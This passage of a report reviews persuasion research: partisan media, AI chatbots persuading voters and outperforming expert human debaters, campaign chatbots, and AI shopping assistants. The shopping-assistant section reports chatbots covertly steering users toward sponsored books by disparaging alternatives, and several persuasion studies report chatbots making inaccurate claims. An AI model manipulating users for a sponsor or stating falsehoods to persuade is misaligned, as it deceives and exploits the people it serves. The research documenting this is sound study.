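An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, supports this last explanation. For seven weeks in 2023, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with.

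The type of content also matters. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to show X users more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic principles. Ten days of this in 2024 changed users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The 2020 experiments changed the feed more broadly, without singling out such posts.

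### Duration, monopoly and audience choice

Long exposure seems to work partly by renewing an effect before it fades. The effect of Fox News did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, perhaps because its viewers kept watching and its audience kept growing. Four weeks of watching CNN had little remaining effect after two months. In Germany, years of anti-Nazi news gave listeners no lasting protection once the broadcasts became pro-Nazi. A channel that keeps its audience may therefore have more influence than an equally persuasive message that people hear only for a while.

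A media monopoly makes it harder for audiences to hear opposing views. NTV had a smaller effect on Russians who used other sources of political news, just as Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more channels. Martin and Yurukoglu also simulated a single owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC who cared only about election results. By 2008, switching all three channels from the most effective pro-Democratic coverage to the most effective pro-Republican coverage could have changed the Republican vote share by more than 25 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because a real owner who did this would lose viewers and advertising revenue. The large Russian effect, on the other hand, may understate the influence of a complete monopoly, because most Russians could receive the opposition channel.

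A channel's owner can also leave things out. A rival campaign can answer a false claim, but viewers who never hear of a politician's mistake do not know there is anything to look up. Broockman and Kalla call this selective omission "partisan coverage filtering" and consider it an important reason their participants' beliefs changed when they switched channels.

People tend to watch channels they already agree with, which usually limits how much those channels can persuade them. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that few committed partisans also watch the other side's channel. But weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up more than half of these channels' audiences, so the channels still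 reach many people they could persuade.

Choice can also prolong the effect on those who do watch. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a channel moves its viewers towards its own position, which makes them want to watch it more. When the researchers removed the preference for like-minded news from the model, viewers saw more of both sides and fewer ended up at the extremes. But the public as a whole moved to the right, because many people who would normally avoid Fox News now watched it.

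## AI chatbots compared with human persuaders

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, as a canvasser does, while a television channel shows every viewer the same programme. Modern chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Researchers have tested how much these models can change people's political opinions, and whether skilled humans can do better.

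### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each exchange typed messages with one of 19 AI models. The model tried to convince each person of one of 707 political positions, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

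Points on this scale measure average agreement, not vote share. If ten people each move from 30 to 40, the average rises by 10 points, but all ten still oppose the position.

The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 41% more than a 200-word text by the same model, which moved them by 6.1 points. The American study *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

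Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In the most effective method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies, and a second model predicted how much each would change the person's opinion. The chatbot then sent the reply with the highest prediction. Freely downloadable models changed opinions by 7.3 points without this method and by 2.3 points more with it, while leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate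 the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

Personalisation added less than half a point, even when the models received a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it, and details such as age and party. This fits the modest results for microtargeted political ads.

The instructions mattered more. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing, which involves listening and exchanging stories, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. That may reflect how well these models imitate deep canvassing more than how well the method itself works.

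Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to provide information. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

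A chatbot combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

### Presidential candidates and ballot measures

A companion study in *Nature*, by Lin, Rand and colleagues, tested chatbots in real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people messaged with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale.

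People who initially opposed the candidate moved further than existing supporters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives the shift towards Trump as 2.3 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the candidate moved by about 10 points.

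The largest shift was on a ballot measure rather than a candidate, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The measure would have legalised psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, and 500 people discussed it with a chatbot. In the British study, people who initially disagreed with a policy position moved by 15.2 points on average, about four times as far as the Trump voters moved towards Harris.

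Voters' existing knowledge probably explains part of this difference. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by September 2024. Broockman and Kalla's messages likewise worked much better for Biden than for the more familiar Trump. However, these experiments are only loosely comparable because their countries, questions and participants differed.

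Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, as saying that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Rand added that a stated intention is not the same as a vote. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that it would try to persuade them. This might have made them more sceptical than voters who talk to a chatbot without knowing either of these things. But they had also agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, which a campaign cannot count on.

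Waldron puts the effect on Trump voters at about four times that of traditional ads in earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30- to 60-second video by a human advocate, talk to a chatbot or see something unrelated. The topic was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

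On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points. The researchers' own video failed to display, so they compared the chatbots with an ad from an earlier experiment. They estimated the ad's effect at 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

The chatbots had far more opportunity to persuade than the videos, because the median conversation had seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot. These results show that a conversation with an AI can persuade more effectively than a short campaign video, but not that the AI would outperform a human who had the same conversation.

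### A contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in the same kind of conversation. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three used ten British policy positions.

The software randomly assigned each arriving participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or a control conversation with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the median persuasive conversation took 14 minutes. Participants answered three questions about the position before and after the conversation, each on a 0–100 scale. The researchers averaged the answers and measured every effect against the control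 group.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was an ordinary sample of British online workers. The second was the most persuasive of 1,154 workers who had competed in a separate four-round tournament over three weeks. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The fourth was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

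The researchers tried to give the experts a good chance. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and every other group had to use the debaters' choices. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For each conversation, debaters and tournament winners also earned £15 multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive would earn £7.50. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to rely on information.

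| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 an hour, none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

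The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. The debaters outperformed ordinary workers by 3.6 points, and the AI outperformed the debaters by more than that.

The AI also won over more opponents. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues. In the first two experiments, the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's.

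However, the contest took place in typed chat, which favored the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people in person. The website also prevented everyone from pasting in text, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. Campaigners who could paste in prepared answers might have been faster. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better, as might persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

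### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect on opinion rose by 1.0 point, but the change was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They moved opinion by 9.7 points compared with the control group, more than any other human group but 4.1 points less than the AI.

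The researchers then limited the AI to about the length and speed of the debaters' replies. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. The restricted version averaged 55 words per reply and waited 92 seconds before sending it. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

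The researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or the normal version, so the result is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on speed and length. If the AI had simply chosen better arguments or understood people better, some of its lead should have remained under the restriction. The restriction changed both speed and length, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

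### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length helped because they let the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

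Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. The restriction lowered their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well the partner understood them by only about 7.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05).

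Making many claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A long, instant reply may give them less chance to think of objections, so speed might matter as well as the number of claims.

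The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers report that 54% more claims meant about 1.6 extra per conversation, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to use information, which had worked well in the *Science* study, did not help overall. It reduced the average effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

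In 71% of conversations with human persuaders, the persuader said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening. These conversations were about as persuasive as those based on facts, and 6.0 points less persuasive than conversations with the AI.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a chatbot about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

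Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser, and those who gave also gave more on average.

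So the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to donations. But the stakes were low, because people were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, whereas fundraisers usually ask for larger or regular gifts from people's own money. The canvassers also worked without the personal contact that made door-to-door fundraisers so effective in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review.

### What remained after five to ten months

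In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, usually about ten months after the conversation and in some cases after five. The table gives the effects for these people only, in points on the 0–100 scale:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
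|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About 86% of the AI's effect had disappeared, and the remaining effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. The AI's lead had shrunk to little more than a quarter of its original size.

The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and another chance to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

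These results make the AI's lead much less important for any campaign that talks to people months before they vote. They matter far less to a fundraiser who collects the money on the spot. Talking to an AI every week might sustain the effect or add to it, but the experiments did not test this.

A remaining effect of 1.9 points is large for a single 14-minute conversation. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect of 12.9 points kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after five months. Opinions may therefore drift back quickly at first and more slowly later, although the two studies used different models and issues.

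The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a human.

### Petitions and the gap between opinions and acts

An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be as good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), using two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI for about seven minutes about either a real petition or a neutral topic. The petitions called for changes such as a proportional voting system, better treatment of pigs and limits on facial recognition.

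To sign the petition, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). In the first experiment, it also led people to donate about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation.

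The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and their effects on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

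Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, increasing the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

This seems to be because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. Facts that persuade sceptics do little for supporters who only need prompting to act. The AI prompted such supporters to sign, much as the Michigan letters got people to vote who already believed they should.

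With only 15 and eight comparisons, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, a chatbot's lead in opinion surveys is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The Save the Children experiment is better evidence about behaviour because it directly compared AI and human persuaders on what people did.

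### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. A typical message introduces the campaign and invites questions, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News, vendors usually restrict the chatbot to material the campaign supplies, to stop it from making things up.

Most people ignored the texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign had sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reported 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, put the response rate at 5% to 10% in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, but the firm's totals work out to about one conversation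 per 100 texts.

In April, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support the liberal candidate Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won by a wide margin and would almost certainly have won without the chatbot, so her victory is not evidence that it worked.

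Vendors' other figures have similar problems. Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of people who reply to Vector's texts stay in the conversation for at least an hour, but people who enjoy talking about politics may not be open to changing their minds. Convos, which built the Wisconsin chatbot, scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate, but a high average could just mean that supporters were more likely to reply. Vector has trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, one of the less successful approaches in the *Science* study.

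Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated video ads, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The strategists NHPR interviewed thought the ads had made little difference, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. It also concerns videos, which viewers can't argue with as they can with a chatbot.

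By early December 2026, no one appeared to have published a field experiment from the midterms on these chatbots. If one in 100 people replied and the conversation moved those who replied by 4 points, the same as for likely Trump voters in the *Nature* study, the average effect across everyone texted would be 0.04 points.

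## AI shopping assistants that favour sponsored products

Few voters reply when a campaign's chatbot texts them, but shoppers often start the conversation by asking a chatbot what to buy. A company might pay the chatbot's owner to recommend its product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much this could change what people choose.

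### Choosing an e-book

In an experiment in January and February 2026, each of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one to receive afterwards. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle books from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, priced from $2.99 to $10. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

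One of the five groups used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four used a chatbot, and each of its searches returned five books, one of them sponsored. In the first chatbot group, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In the third, the chatbot had the same instruction, but people saw a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. In the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

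After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias, then decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the $1.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
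| Chatbot, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. Compared with placement alone in the chatbot, the persuasion rate was 47% (an increase of 34.4 percentage points, divided by the 73.2% who did not choose a sponsored book with placement alone). The highest rate for consumers in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review was 6.9%. The chatbot ran on one of five models from different companies, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

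The share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the label may still have helped. The comparison is also less reliable because the people who saw the label took part at least two weeks after those who did not.

### What readers noticed

Most people did not notice that the chatbot was steering them. Salvi and colleagues also calculated a stricter detection score, the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% with persuasion, 9.5% with hidden persuasion and about 3% with placement alone. People who noticed the persuasion usually named the right books.

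Even with the label and warning, the score was only 35.1%. The researchers suspect that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought a chatbot that openly promotes a book is not biased.

The chatbot rarely made outright false claims about the books. It praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives, often tied it to the reader's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about it than about the others. It also made the alternatives sound less appealing by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly.

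Disparaging the alternatives was more closely linked to readers choosing sponsored books than praise was. In a statistical model, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot attached warnings to all the other books and none to the sponsored ones. Flat descriptions of the alternatives were linked to a 19-point increase, and personalisation to a 12-point increase. But the chatbot chose its own tactics, so these figures may partly reflect which readers were easy to persuade. When told to hide its intent, it personalised about half as much and largely stopped giving the alternatives flat descriptions.

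### Redirecting a purchase or creating one

Persuasion can redirect a purchase from one product to another, or cause a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. The book experiment is strong evidence that persuasion can redirect purchases, because everyone had to choose a book and persuasion changed which one they chose.

The choice between the book and $1 comes closer to measuring demand. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The rates were slightly higher in all three persuasion groups than in the placement groups, so persuasion could still have increased demand modestly.

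Suppose that 350 of every 1,000 readers want a book more than a dollar, whatever the chatbot tells them, and that they choose sponsored books as often as everyone else. Of these 350, about 94 would take a sponsored book with placement alone, and about 214 would with persuasion. Persuasion would therefore shift 120 sales from other publishers to the sponsors without increasing total sales. That could be worth a lot to a sponsor, but publishers could not all gain this way if every one of them paid for the same promotion.

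Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, since they kept the books it had promoted about as readily as people in the other groups kept theirs. Indifference could also explain this. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many probably did not care much which book they had.

Learning the truth changed few decisions. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion group, including the one that had seen the labels, and by 3 points with placement in the chatbot. In the persuasion group without labels, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar. However, nobody could exchange the book for a different one, so the other 126 may still have regretted not choosing an unsponsored book. (The researchers eventually paid people the price of the book instead of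 sending it, but nobody knew this when they made their choices.)

### Why the effect was so large

The median Facebook campaign changed the behaviour of about 2 in every 10,000 people who saw it, while the chatbot changed the choice of about 34 in every 100 people. But persuading the chatbot's users was much easier. Most people who see an advertisement on Facebook are not shopping, so the advertisement has to interest them in a product and get them to pay for it. The readers who used the chatbot had already agreed to pick a book, and the book was free.

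The books were also close substitutes, since all of them came from readers' lists of recommendations and the search tool had matched them to each person's request. A reader who had never heard of any of the five had no loyalty for the chatbot to overcome, unlike a voter with a favourite party or a shopper who has bought the same coffee for 20 years. And a poor choice did the reader almost no harm.

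Finally, the chatbot controlled most of what people learned about the books. It described both the sponsored book and its competitors, and the researchers had asked people not to look the books up online. In ordinary advertising, a company can praise its own product, but its rivals advertise too, and the shop displays all the products.

The experiment directly tested only the chatbot's part in this, by comparing neutral descriptions with persuasive ones. The other conditions were the same for everyone, so their importance is an inference. Salvi and colleagues point out that people might be harder to steer when buying electronics or financial products. But a real sponsor could do better by promoting each book only to readers likely to enjoy it.

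An assistant can influence a choice without making the recommendation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated shoppers choosing between two products. An assistant asked each shopper one question about their preferences, and a separate AI model, which was not told who the sponsor was, then recommended a product. When the assistant had instructions to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out its rival's, the share of sponsored choices rose by 30 percentage points. A milder commercial instruction had no effect. The result comes from simulated shoppers, a single recommending model and only 40 test cases.

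*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request to see the options in a table stopped twelve AI models from favouring sponsored products. But shoppers are unlikely to take such precautions if they do not suspect the assistant of bias.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and other chatbots

Google began showing ads in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans, and in May it began letting businesses buy ads directly. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. By the end of August, its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

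These ads are very different from the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. OpenAI labels them, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and says they do not influence those answers. *Ads inside AI* (2026), by the ad-blocking company Adblock Plus, describes tests in which ChatGPT's answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand advertised below it. Microsoft's Copilot also puts ads below its answers, but it introduces them with a message explaining how they relate to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

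Researchers outside OpenAI have measured some of the sales that followed. In an October 2026 working paper, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze used sales records from 102 websites that advertised in ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* gives their results for American visitors:

| | ChatGPT ad | Google search ad |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
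| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |

Of 87 advertisers that ran ads on both ChatGPT and Google, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT. For 73 of them, ChatGPT ads brought 18,726 visits and no sales. At the average rate for Google's ads, that many visits would have produced about 220 purchases. One advertiser accounted for two thirds of the purchases that followed ChatGPT ads.

Whether the ads pay for themselves depends on the price of a click, which is much less certain. The largest account with public figures paid $1.72 per click, so at 89 cents of revenue per visit it would get back about 52 cents for every dollar spent. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* notes that this estimate combines average revenue from many websites with the price one account paid.

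None of these figures measures how many sales the ads caused. Some buyers would have bought anyway, as apparently would most people who clicked on eBay's search ads. This could inflate Google's figures more than ChatGPT's. Others may have seen a ChatGPT ad and bought the product later without clicking on the ad. Kaiser and Schulze found no rise in visits from other sources after companies started advertising, but they could have detected only a large one. OpenAI's automated ad checks can also look like customer visits, which would make each real visit seem less valuable than it was.

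OpenAI's own evidence is more favourable but much thinner. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose revenue was three times its ad spending over 28 days, but a company choosing its own examples will naturally pick a success. An executive at Measured, which works with OpenAI to measure the ads, told Modern Retail that results had generally been "pretty bad" (*Why ChatGPT ads won't likely impact holiday sales in a major way*).

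Regional experiments like eBay's could answer the question, but Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable* reported that such tests of ChatGPT ads were still at an early stage in October 2026.

The effect of ordinary, unpaid recommendations is even harder to measure. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people asked chatbots for help with a purchase. The chatbot suggested products or places to buy them in 52, but nobody later mentioned buying anything, and most people did not write again about the purchase. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, also cites a July 2026 survey of American adults. Among those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they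 had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. The survey does not separate new purchases from redirected ones, since someone who had already decided to buy a phone and asked a chatbot which one to get would count as a buyer.

An unpaid recommendation from ChatGPT may be worth more to a seller than an ad there. Before the ads arrived, about 2.2% of visits from links in ChatGPT's answers led to a purchase, six times the rate for its ads. Part of the gap may be because the figures cover different websites and people who follow a recommendation they asked for are more ready to buy. But the gap gives OpenAI a reason to bring advertising closer to the answers, and the company says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. Kaiser and Schulze expect that closer ads would make each click more valuable but lead more people to stop trusting ChatGPT's answers.

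## How far these effects limit what a better-than-human persuader could achieve

Persuasion easily influenced readers choosing a free e-book but hardly affected voters near the end of a presidential race. The table compares all nine cases.

| Case | Exposure | Outcome | Effect | Duration | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television ads for grocery brands | 10% more advertising | Sales | 0.14% more | Half gone in six or seven weeks (assumed) | Rival brands, prices, habit |
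| eBay's search ads | An ad beside the search results | Sales | 37 cents back per dollar spent | Short test only | eBay's own free links |
| OxyContin | Sales visits every three or four weeks | Supply per person | Over 2.5 times as much | Gap in deaths grew for two decades | Very little |
| Late contact in American general elections | One visit or call | Choice of candidate | 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66) | Even early effects faded by election day | Both parties, news, party labels |
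| Presidential television ads | About 22 more ads per person than the other side | Candidate's lead | 0.5 points | About a week in a Texas test | Heavy advertising by both sides |
| Michigan's Neighbors letter | One letter | Turnout | 8.1 points | Faded in later elections | Almost none |
| Fox News | A channel on local cable for up to four years | Republican vote share | 0.4 to 0.7 points | No sign of shrinking by 2004 | Other channels |
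| AI chatbots | One 14-minute chat | Opinion, on a 0–100 scale | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months | None during the chat |
| AI shopping assistant | One search for a free book | Choice of a sponsored book | 34 points | Needed to last only until the choice | Rival books, described by the assistant |

These effects are measured in different units, so a larger number does not always mean a more persuasive message. The OxyContin figure also includes the effect of the prescription forms and of patients' dependence on the drug.

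### The argument for a limit

Some researchers infer from results like these that even a much better persuader would achieve little. Their argument has three premises:

1. Large, well-funded campaigns run by skilled people usually change behaviour only slightly.
2. They change little because people have habits, already know most of what the campaign tells them, hear from rivals and pay little attention.
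3. A better message removes none of these obstacles.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) make much the same argument about AI and elections. They point out that spending on the 2024 American elections exceeded $15 billion, although experiments find that political advertising has only small effects. In their view, most mass persuasion fails unless it fits what people already want or value. Campaigns urging people to quit smoking, for example, have had little effect compared with raising the price of cigarettes.

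The first premise is true of grocery brands, eBay's search ads and late campaigning in general elections, but not of OxyContin, the Michigan letters or the shopping assistant, so the argument cannot cover all persuasion. It applies only where the obstacles in the second premise are present and a better persuader could not get around them.

### Better messages and larger audiences

Research on how to write messages gives the third premise some support. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story instead of citing statistics. For the typical choice, the correlation between using the better version and persuading people was about 0.10, which is roughly the difference between persuading 55% of an audience and 45%.

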